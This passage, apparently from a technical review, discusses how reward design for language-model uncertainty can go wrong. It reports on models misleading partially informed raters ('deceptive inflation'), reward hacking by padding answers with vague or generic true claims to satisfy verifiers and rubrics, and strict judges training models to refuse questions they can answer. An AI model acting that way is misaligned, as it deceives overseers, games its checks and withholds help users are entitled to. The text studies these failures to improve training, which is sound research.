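They repeated only the story task with the general reward model, and not the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their results make the original study a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people. However, the faulty setup looks a lot like the charter question, because neither the model nor the source of its reward could look up the answer. The model also had to pick one of two answers and argue for it, so it could not abstain.

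### Raters who see only part of the picture

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of this problem. Their rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares options by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the rater. They prove that if this isn't what is truly best, the resulting behaviour must show at least one of two faults when compared with ideal behaviour:

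- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the result by more on average, and the behaviour looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the result by less on average, but its true value is lower.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained to Filan the difference between deceptive inflation and overjustification. A child told to clean the house can sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. He can also overjustify by repeatedly carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television, so that they see him working.

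In the charter example, the hedge has the highest true value, so it is the ideal reply. If the date is wrong, the hedge is worth −0.5 but looks worth 0.3, an overestimate of 0.8. A plain assertion is worth −2 but looks worth 0.4, an overestimate of 2.4. The date is wrong four times in ten, so asserting it raises the average overestimate from 0.32 to 0.96, while the apparent value rises from 0.3 to 0.4. These two increases meet both conditions for deceptive inflation, neither of which depends on what the model intends. A model that knows the date but faces a sceptical rater might instead overjustify, adding three paragraphs on the charter's history for a user who only wanted the year.

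A designer who knows how raters form their beliefs can account for this in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where standard RLHF failed, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The modified training found the best behaviour in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

They also point out that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the model behaves could give correct feedback on average without seeing anything. They call this unrealistic, but a designer could approximate it by telling raters how often the model has been right on similar questions. A rater who is told "60%" and isn't swayed by fluent prose would score the hedged answer above the unhedged one. But the figure goes out of date as training changes the model, and it is the same for dates the model knows and dates it invents.

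### Why a flat bonus pays for hedging everything

If fluent assertions mislead raters, a designer might tell them to favour hedged answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and any hedge adds 0.2. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it earns p on average when stated plainly and p + 0.2 when hedged. The model therefore scores best by hedging every answer, whether it is guessing at p = 0.05 or almost certain at p = 0.99.

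The same bonus would do less damage with the earlier point values and accurate labels. It would raise the threshold for a plain assertion only from 0.75 to 0.85, because a hedge would still earn less than an assertion when the answer is right. But a rater who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't apply that difference, so the bonus would be the only difference between the scores for hedges and assertions.

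A flat bonus for hedging can at best cancel an existing bias against it. If raters habitually score every hedged answer 0.85 points lower, as in the example from the first section, a bonus of 0.85 makes hedged and plain answers score the same. The model then no longer has a reason to avoid hedging, but it still isn't rewarded for hedging in the right places. Instructions that reward humility without specifying when it is appropriate can lead to evasive answers, as InstructGPT's reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin suggests.

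### Letting raters say "cannot tell"

A "cannot tell" option stops raters from inventing verdicts, but the designer must decide how it affects the reward. If the designer drops the items marked "cannot tell", the reward model has to extrapolate to them from questions that raters could check. If the designer counts them as ties, training pushes an invented date and an honest "I don't know" towards the same score.

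Giving a fixed score to answers the rater marks "cannot tell" creates an incentive for an unsure model to make claims that nobody can verify, including vague ones. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and one marked "cannot tell" 0. If a model is only 30% sure of an answer, its expected score is −0.4 when the rater can check the answer and 0 when the rater can't.

The option is most useful for sending items to an expert or a search. Raters also need to be able to choose it without losing money or credit.

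### Asking for a probability

Raters can estimate how likely the answer is to be right and let a formula calculate the points, so they don't have to decide how many points a hedge should get. The designer can also show raters only the claim, "The town received its charter in 1358," without the hedge or the fluent prose, so that the wording can't sway them. The formula still uses the original reply to determine whether to apply the points for a hedge or for an assertion.

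Asking raters for a probability doesn't correct a mistaken belief. A rater who says 80% still gives the assertion 0.4 points and the hedge 0.3. But the designer can check stated probabilities on questions with known answers. If the claims that raters put at 80% turn out to be right 60% of the time, the formula can use 0.6 instead, and the hedge scores higher. With yes-or-no verdicts, the designer couldn't tell these claims from the ones raters were sure of.

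Payment affects what raters report. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence in steps of 25 points and paid their programming raters as follows.

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 |

A rater with no idea whether the program works would expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by admitting doubt. Claiming certainty also pays best even if the rater leans only slightly toward one answer. The researchers say this is not a proper scoring rule because they wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities.

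A payment based on the Brier score would fix this. Suppose a rater receives $9 minus nine times the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. A rater who believes 60% would then expect $5.40 from saying 100%, $6.64 from saying 75% and $6.75 from saying 50%, so the closest available answer pays best. The designer can make these payments only where the truth is known, but if raters can't tell which items those are, they will have reason to be honest on every item.

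### Telling raters to look the answer up

Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. In ordinary answers, the crowdworkers still reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, they had less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

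Raters who are told to look things up need enough time and pay to do it. The designer could also require a link and the sentence that supports the verdict, which would show whether the rater had found anything. "No source found" should be a separate verdict from "wrong", or the model will lose points for true but obscure answers.

The order of the questions may help too. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores tracked specific errors more closely when the same person had checked for those errors first. Raters should therefore judge whether the date is right before they say how much they like the reply.

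### Asking what is uncertain and why

A rater who can't tell whether a hedge is justified can still see whether it is specific. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) uses a five-point scale for doubt in medical answers. False certainty scores 1, and a generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2. Naming the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, scores 3. To score 5, a reply must separate what is established from what is probable, explain the uncertainty and, where relevant, suggest a next step. Nobody has yet tested whether raters using the scale agree.

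A doctor can check this kind of hedge by seeing that the X-ray is missing from the case. In the charter example, the doubt comes from gaps in the model's own knowledge. "I'm not sure, because I may be confusing 1358 with 1385" is specific, but the rater can't tell whether the model is confusing the two. If such explanations always earn extra points, the model can attach one to every answer, and the extra points become a flat bonus again.

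The five-point honesty scale mentioned in the first section also favours precise doubt. A reply with small mistakes scores 5 if it specifies where it may be wrong, but 4 if its doubt is general. *Tulu 3* (2024) prints a version adapted from one by the team behind *UltraFeedback* (2023), a collection of AI feedback, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has a similar one.

For a single fact like the charter's date, though, the scale never favors hedging. A right answer scores 5 if confident and 4 if hedged, "I don't know" scores 3, and a wrong answer scores 2 if hedged and 1 if confident. If a developer used these scores as rewards, an answer with probability p of being right would earn an average of 4p + 1 if confident and 2p + 2 if hedged. All three replies earn 3 at p = 0.5. Above that, the confident answer earns the most, and below it "I don't know" does. For the charter, where p = 0.6, the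 confident answer earns 3.4 and the hedged one 3.2.

### Rubrics that experts write in advance

Experts can decide in advance which questions call for doubt, as they did for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and gives the example of a user who demands a final cause for a headache but refuses to give more details. A reply earns 5 points for hedging appropriately and 5 for both answering and recommending professional advice.

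This is better than a flat bonus because it applies only where a physician has judged that doubt is appropriate. Criteria can also penalize overclaiming. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which used such rubrics for training, describes a question about saffron tea for mild depression. A reply lost 10 points for calling the tea as effective as antidepressants and gained 7 for discussing the trials and acknowledging their uncertainty. The trained model earned the 7 points and avoided the penalty, while the original model did the opposite, but this is a single example chosen by the researchers.

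But these criteria describe what is uncertain in medicine or in the user's message, and can't describe what a particular model doesn't know. If the charter survives in an archive, a historian writing a rubric would see no reason to reward doubt about its date, even though the model gets such dates wrong four times in ten.

A model can also satisfy many criteria by adding text. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria concern the presence of something in the reply. In the paper's experiments, a judge that didn't see the rubric compared trained models with the original. The trained models kept winning on completeness, but in every run they fell behind on factual correctness, and more steeply when a weak verifier had applied the rubric in training. A criterion such as "expresses uncertainty" has the same weakness, since one added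 sentence can satisfy it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, add that a rubric's wording and format can also change the scores.

### Checking the raters

The easiest check is to measure how often raters agree, and the designer should calculate this separately for hedged answers. Physicians can agree that a criterion matters but disagree on whether a reply meets it. *RubricsTree* (2026) used HealthBench's consensus criteria as a training reward, on the grounds that they are unambiguous and physicians agree on them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians applying these criteria disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%.

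Disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, for conversations that test hedging, and highest, at 30.0%, for those that test whether the model asks for missing details. In a subset with extra labels, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where medical knowledge was uncertain, about the same as where nothing was uncertain. This suggests putting more context into the questions that raters see, although these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

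High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. Two raters who each pass a random 80% of plausible dates will agree 68% of the time. If both instead pass whatever sounds fluent, they will agree every time without knowing any more about the charter. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the two raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged (kappa 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After rereading the definitions and rescoring the same answers, they reached 1.0. This shows the value of clear definitions, but Jiang and colleagues recommend testing a revised rubric on answers that nobody has scored before.

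Planted questions with known answers test raters' accuracy directly, but they have to be hard enough to show whether raters catch plausible errors. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters spotted answers that belonged to a different question more than 97% of the time yet missed most factual errors, so they were paying attention but were poor at checking facts. A better set would include right and wrong answers, each in a plain and a hedged version, so that the designer can measure how wording changes the share that raters pass. With 100 wrong answers and a true pass rate of 30%, the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 wrong answers.

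Planted questions may still be easier than the real ones, so experts should also check a random sample of ordinary items. The sample has to include answers that raters confidently approved, because experts who saw only flagged answers would miss the most convincing errors. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few full checks with many partial ones, which take fewer resources.

Both sets need fresh answers as training proceeds. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study approved 41.0% of one model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, so a correction based on the first figure would have been badly out of date by the end.

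## Getting labels from search-based checks and judge models

A contractor with less than three minutes for two answers can look up very little, but a verifier program can run a search for every claim and supply the label instead. Verifiers make mistakes too, so a and b are now the verifier's probabilities of passing a right answer and a wrong one.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A history of the Moravian town might contain thirty claims, too many for a single verdict of "right" or "wrong". VeriScore, a 2024 method for measuring factual accuracy, uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims that can be looked up. A search engine retrieves pages for each claim, and a language model decides whether they support it.

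Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a training reward. The original program took about two minutes per answer, so they ran its steps in parallel and got the time below five seconds. If an answer has T claims and the search supports F of them, it earns

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

where B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep the answer relevant.

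They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this formula. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o choosing between the trained model's answers and the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
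| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The second version had the best factual scores and the least popular answers because the model had learned to add true but general statements. When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were "not readily available", then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

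The formula explains this. Adding a claim with probability p of being right changes the first term from F/(T + 1) to an average of (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an improvement only if

p > F/(T + 1)

Adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. An answer with no claims scores 0, so any guess is better than a bare "I don't know". After ten supported facts about medieval towns, the score is 10/11, or 0.91, so a model that is 60% sure of the charter's date does better to leave it out. In the answer about Wildes, all of the reward came from the facts that followed the admission of doubt.

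### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler rule, the Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search over these pages finds the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compares them with the whole answer. The answer earns 0 if it contradicts any passage and 1 otherwise. This takes a quarter to half as long as checking each claim separately.

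"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. In the formula for abstention bonuses, this means b = 1 and k = 0, which puts the threshold for answering at 1. A model trained only to maximize this reward would answer only when certain. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which rarely abstained, keeps it answering.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is a score for general answer quality, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

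| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model trained with Binary RAR abstained 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

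How well this works depends on the weight of the drift penalty. In one comparison, the model produced very short, uninformative answers at a weight of 0.001 but not at 0.003. The main run with the 8B model used 0.001 without losing quality, so a designer probably has to find a safe weight for each model.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) retested both rewards and found smaller gains. Its score combines the share of supported claims with their number. Averaged over five question sets, Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with VeriScore and 65.8 with Binary RAR. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either reward. Different training prompts or settings may explain Qwen's poor results, but a designer shouldn't count on the original gains.

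Luo and colleagues preferred to use the labels for fine-tuning. They checked each step of a model's reasoning with VeriScore and marked it as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, removing or softening claims from unreliable steps. The model learned to write both the marks and the revised answer, so where it softens its wording depends on VeriScore's judgments. The fine-tuning raised the scores to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and 71.8 for Llama.

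### Scoring the confidence in each sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model reads the sentence together with retrieved evidence and rates how accurate it is. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a sentence with confidence c and accuracy f earns

f·ln c + (1 − f)·ln(1 − c)

and the answer earns the average over its sentences, after some rescaling. This is the log score from the section on proper scoring rules, extended to sentences that are partly right. The best c is the accuracy that the model expects the fact-checker to find.

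With Llama 3 8B, training raised the rank correlation between sentences' confidence and accuracy from 0.01 to 0.69 on biographies. It rose from 0.09 to 0.63 on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other topics that users had brought up with chatbots. Calibration error fell from 24% to 11% on biographies but rose from 6% to 8% on WildHallucinations. Before training, the model was already fairly well calibrated on WildHallucinations, even though its confidence in a sentence was barely correlated with the sentence's accuracy.

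In these runs, a copy of the model being trained did the fact-checking, so a small model can give useful labels when given the evidence. GPT-4o did the checking for the final test.

This reward doesn't penalize a false sentence if its confidence is low enough. Tan and colleagues list LoVeC among the methods that treat accuracy as secondary to calibration. The reward also gives the model a reason to avoid difficult subjects, because with honest confidence, a sentence with a 60% chance of being right scores −0.67 on average, while one with a 99% chance scores −0.06. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward for informative answers and report that neither length nor overall accuracy suffered.

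### What a hedge earns from each verifier

The table gives the average reward for four replies about the charter, again with p = 0.6. These values hold if the retrieved pages settle the date and the first two verifiers ignore the words "I think". The VeriScore column covers only the accuracy term. For LoVeC, the stated confidence is 9 out of 10 for the plain date and the vague reply, and 6 for the hedged date.

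| Reply | VeriScore | Binary RAR | LoVeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1358." | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.98 |
| "I think it was 1358." | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| "It dates from the medieval period." | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.11 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 1.00 | No claim to score |

Of the three rewards, only LoVeC's rewards the hedge, but all three score the vague reply at least as high as any other reply. The relevance term in the VeriScore reward can't change this, because it was worth only 0.1 in training and the vague reply leads by 0.2.

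A verifier's instructions determine whether it ignores "I think". For their VeriScore comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues instructed the claim-extraction model to keep the factual content of phrases such as "may be" if documents or reputable reports back it, and to drop pure speculation. If the model keeps the claim, "The charter may date from 1358" becomes "The charter dates from 1358", and the hedge has no effect on the reward. But the extraction model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it cannot check whether any document mentions the date. If it drops the claim as speculation, the claim is never verified. The model being trained could then add any number of invented claims, each with a "may", without lowering its score.

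The instructions for Binary RAR's verifier have no rule for hedges. If the verifier let "I think it was 1385" pass because the model hadn't quite asserted it, the model could guarantee itself the full reward by hedging every sentence. A designer should write an explicit rule for hedges and test it with matched pairs, as in the audit of reward models.

The two rewards also treat missing evidence differently: VeriScore gives credit only for claims that a retrieved page supports, while Binary RAR gives credit for any claim that no page contradicts. Suppose p is 0.6 and the retrieved pages mention the date of a town's charter half the time. VeriScore then passes half of the right dates and none of the wrong ones, so the label probability q is 0.3. Binary RAR passes every right date and half of the wrong ones, so q is 0.8. Rewarding a model with VeriScore therefore teaches it to avoid obscure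 facts, while Binary RAR teaches it to guess at them confidently. Chen, Asai and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than three pages, which helps, but three pages about a town may all omit the charter date.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, penalize vague answers for the facts they omit. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and put the supported ones on a checklist. During training, an answer loses credit if it contradicts an item on the list or leaves it out. A small reward model, trained on the results of the Wikipedia checks, scores the answer's claims for truthfulness, so training needs no further searches.

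One version gives a weight of 1/3 to the share of checklist items that the answer gets right and 2/3 to the share of attempted items that it gets right. Suppose the charter's date is on a list of n items and the answer gets all the others right. Attempting the date gains p/(3n) on average from the first term and loses 2(1 − p)/(3n) from the second, so it raises the expected score when p is above 2/3. This is an ordinary abstention threshold, and a model that omits a date it knows well lowers its expected score. But an item gets onto the list if one of eight samples contained it, and the checklist doesn't specify how a less certain model should word the date.

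### Checking a random share of answers

Some labels need a human expert, such as a historian searching an archive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. At that rate, checking every answer in a training run with 30,000 answers would cost $120,000, and checking 10% of them would cost $12,000.

The incentive stays the same if the designer picks which answers to check at random after the model has written them. Let s be the share of answers checked and S the reward an answer would get with an accurate label. The designer gives a reward of S/s if the answer is checked and 0 if it isn't. The average reward is s·(S/s) = S, so the answer that was best under full checking is still best. For the charter at 60% confidence, the reward formula of Damani and colleagues gives 0.84 if the date is right and −0.36 if it is wrong. With s = 0.1, a checked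 answer gets 8.4 or −3.6.

This makes the reward noisier. The average reward stays at 0.36, but its standard deviation rises from 0.59 to 2.15, so the model needs about 13 times as many answers to learn the average equally well. Leaving out the division by s would make the numbers smaller, but it would also shrink this reward to a tenth of its size relative to any others, such as a score for style.

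With GRPO, it is better to select whole questions for checking than individual replies. One trip to the archive settles the date for all eight replies in a group, and the designer can leave unchecked questions out of the update. If the designer checked only some replies in a group, the others would score 0 regardless of their quality, and dividing by the standard deviation would undo the scaling by s.

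A cheap verifier can reduce the noise. Every answer earns J, the reward based on the verifier's label, and a checked answer also earns (S − J)/s, so the average is again S. If the verifier passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the standard deviation in the charter example falls from 2.15 to 1.64. Unlike Liu and Chen's correction, this one doesn't require knowing the verifier's error rates. It still works if the verifier is worse on obscure towns, or gets worse as the model learns what it accepts.

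All of this works only if the model cannot predict which answers will be checked. If historians check only questions in English, the model can learn to bluff in Czech while staying honest in English. An unchecked answer must also never count as wrong, since that would penalize the model for answering.

### Waiting for the outcome

The outcome of a forecast provides a label that is usually accurate and needs no annotation, but it arrives late, so training environments such as *FutureWorld* store each prediction until the outcome is known. The delay doesn't change the best confidence to state, because the score depends only on the prediction as the model originally made it.

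Waiting for labels complicates training because the model may have changed a great deal by the time they arrive, and algorithms such as GRPO work best on answers written by the current model or a recent version of it. The designer can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened but came after the model's training data ends. The designer then has to make sure that no document the model can read reveals the result.

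Labels that arrive early can also mislead. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about whether a court will rule before the end of the year, and each ruling has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the months. By the end of June, 15 questions will have resolved as "yes" and none as "no", because a "no" is certain only when the year ends. A model trained on the answers available in June would learn that such rulings always come. Scoring every question at its deadline avoids this.

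### Using a judge model as the verifier

When an answer can't be checked against a retrieved page or a later outcome, a designer may ask another language model whether it is correct. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to study what a model learns from such a judge.

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With accurate labels, a model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The judges saw the question and the answer but no reference answer. Each judge gave a probability that the answer was correct, and Yue and Vance chose how high it had to be for the answer to be accepted.

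The table shows how Llama answered new questions from PopQA after training with different graders. The last column covers former states whose capitals Llama had named correctly before training. "Strict" means a threshold at which the grader accepts 35% of the untrained model's answers.

| Grader | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% | 2% |
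| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 68% | 6% | 26% | 42% |
| Qwen judge, strict | 38% | Under 1% | 61% | 98% |
| Majority of five judges, strict | 35% | Under 1% | 65% | 95% |
| Qwen judge that sees the reference answer | 80% | 9% | 11% | 0% |

With its threshold at 0.5, the judge taught almost no abstention. It accepted 87% of Llama's right answers in training but also 49% of the wrong ones, so

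q = 0.49 + 0.38p

This is above 0.5 whenever p is above about 3%. Guessing pays on nearly every question, and Llama duly guessed.

Telling the judge to accept an answer only when certain barely made it stricter, as it still accepted 76% of Llama's answers, down from 80%. Raising the threshold did make it stricter, but only at 0.98 did acceptance fall to about 35%. At that threshold, the judge accepted 44% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, so even an answer that is certainly right earns only 0.44 on average, less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". Llama could still gain by answering, but only on the kinds of question where the judge accepted more answers than usual.

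### How twelve answers cost a whole category

Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" because it gave that answer a 96% probability of being correct, and the threshold was 98%.

Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama had answered correctly for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it refused to answer for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones. It answered "I don't know" for the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam but still gave the capital of Kazakhstan. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right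 answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused. The training had made Llama refuse these questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

To show that the twelve answers were responsible, they copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on those twelve.

| Of the twelve right answers, rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
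| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect doesn't require a very strict grader. Even when the list accepted as many answers as the answer key, rejecting all twelve raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. In both cases, Llama abstained on fewer than 10% of ordinary test questions.

The trained model also exaggerated its judge's pattern of rejections. For example, the strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of the correct capitals that Llama gave for former states, but only 46% for present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones. One likely reason is that the model can recognize a former state from the question, but has no access to the judge's reasons for accepting one capital and rejecting another.

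This doesn't show up in overall statistics. At the same overall rate of abstention, models trained with strict judges refused about 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The strict judges had mostly changed which known answers the models refused to give. Questions of the form "In what country is X?" were a second affected category. On new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered correctly, models trained with strict judges refused 83%, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

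### Juries, answer keys and better judges

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When one strict judge rejected a right PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, depending on the model, and training with it led Llama to refuse 95% of the known capitals and Qwen to refuse 85%. The vote was better than the individual judges at separating right answers from wrong ones. A looser version would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train with it.

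An answer key can do similar damage. On NQ-open, a set of real search queries, the key accepts only a few short strings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a later audit counted as right. If it accepts 62% of right answers and no wrong ones, answering scores better than abstaining on average only when p is above 0.5/0.62, or 81%. The rejections were spread over all kinds of questions, and training on them led to general refusal. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and its score under accurate labels fell slightly, from 61.1 to 59.8 out of 100. In four of six runs, Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything. Those four models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

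Graders with more knowledge avoided this problem. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, neither model refused to name a capital it had previously been able to name. The same was true with the Qwen judge at its ordinary threshold when it could see the reference answer. But the graders' knowledge hardly carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained one, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. At equal rates of abstention, the models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower on average, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 points higher. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrects about one new answer in a hundred. Training mostly taught the models to use their own uncertainty without having to answer 32 times, so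 Yue and Vance also tested a reward based on the model's own majority answer.

They also tried leaving the judge lenient and raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. The former capitals mostly remained, but Qwen still answered 33% of questions wrongly with the Qwen judge, twice as many as with the answer key. A higher reward for abstaining can't make up for a judge that accepts too many false answers.

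### How far these results reach

The models were small, the answers were a few words long, and a strong penalty kept the trained models close to the originals. Most comparisons had only two to six runs for each combination of model and grader, and some combinations varied widely. When the Qwen judge accepted as many answers as the key, for instance, Llama refused from 10% to 68% of the known former capitals across runs. Both lost categories come from PopQA, and Yue and Vance wrote the list of capitals after noticing the rejections in their training data. Sonnet was one of the graders and also the auditor that decided which answers were right, although human annotators agreed with the audit 93% of the time.

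Nobody knows yet whether long answers show the same pattern. Yue and Vance began studying this with harmless and harmful requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster by category, so they had nothing to test. The strongest evidence comes from the experiments in which they set twelve verdicts by hand, because only those verdicts differed between the runs.

A designer can check for the problem with little effort. Before training, the designer should have the judge score answers that the model gives consistently, and count the rejections for each kind of question. After training, the designer should count refusals the same way, then block "I don't know" on a sample of the refused questions to see whether the model can still produce the answers.

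### Learning the verifier's doubts

Yue and Vance gave their models no way to hedge, but the same labels would distort hedges too. The strict Qwen judge accepted 13% of Llama's correct answers about former capitals and 86% of those about present-day ones. Under a proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state is q, so a model trained on these labels would learn to state about 13% confidence in a former capital such as Rome and 86% in a present-day one such as Astana, even if it got both right every time. Under the five-outcome points from earlier, it would say "I don't know" instead of Rome and give Astana without a hedge.

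A user would take this as a sign of what the model knows, but it reflects what the judge accepts. Binary RAR would produce the opposite error on an obscure charter, where the model would sound sure of an invented date because no page contradicts it. In both cases the model learns to express confidence based on the verifier's results instead of its own uncertainty. A calibration test with the same verifier would miss both errors, so the designer needs to test against answers that someone has confirmed independently and separate the results by kind of question.

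## Rewarding agreement when no verifier exists

The judges and answer keys that Yue and Vance tested passed on very little of their knowledge, so a grader may not need any knowledge. Some methods reward an answer for agreeing with other answers, or for helping to predict them, without anyone checking whether it is true. For the charter question, the designer would need only more answers, not an archive or a judge model.

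### Paying the model's own majority answer

Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer became the answer key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned anything. They used the same point values as with their judges. The sampling takes 24,000 short answers in total, while a judge may have to grade up to 30,720 in every training run.

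They used the same cut of 20 for both models and all three question sets, including TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The table shows scores on new questions with accurate labels. A right answer counts 100, "I don't know" 50 and a wrong answer 0. The last column gives the number of samples that must agree before the model's answer is right half the time.

| Model and questions | Own vote | Answer key | Agreement needed |
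|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 of 32 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 of 32 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 of 32 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 of 32 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 of 32 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 of 32 |

Models trained on their own vote scored on average 0.2 points lower than models trained on the answer key. With only six combinations of model and question set, the margin of error for other models and questions is about two points either way. Training on the vote was also more stable, since none of its 18 runs produced a model that always abstained, while four of the six answer-key runs for Qwen on NQ-open did. The table excludes those four runs.

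The models also still gave most of the capitals that strict judges had taught them to withhold. Qwen refused to give 9% of the former capitals it knew and Llama 11%, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

An untrained model that votes on each new question scores about 1.4 points higher than a model trained on the vote when both abstain at the same rate. Training with the answer key doesn't beat the untrained model either.

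### When the model agrees on a wrong answer

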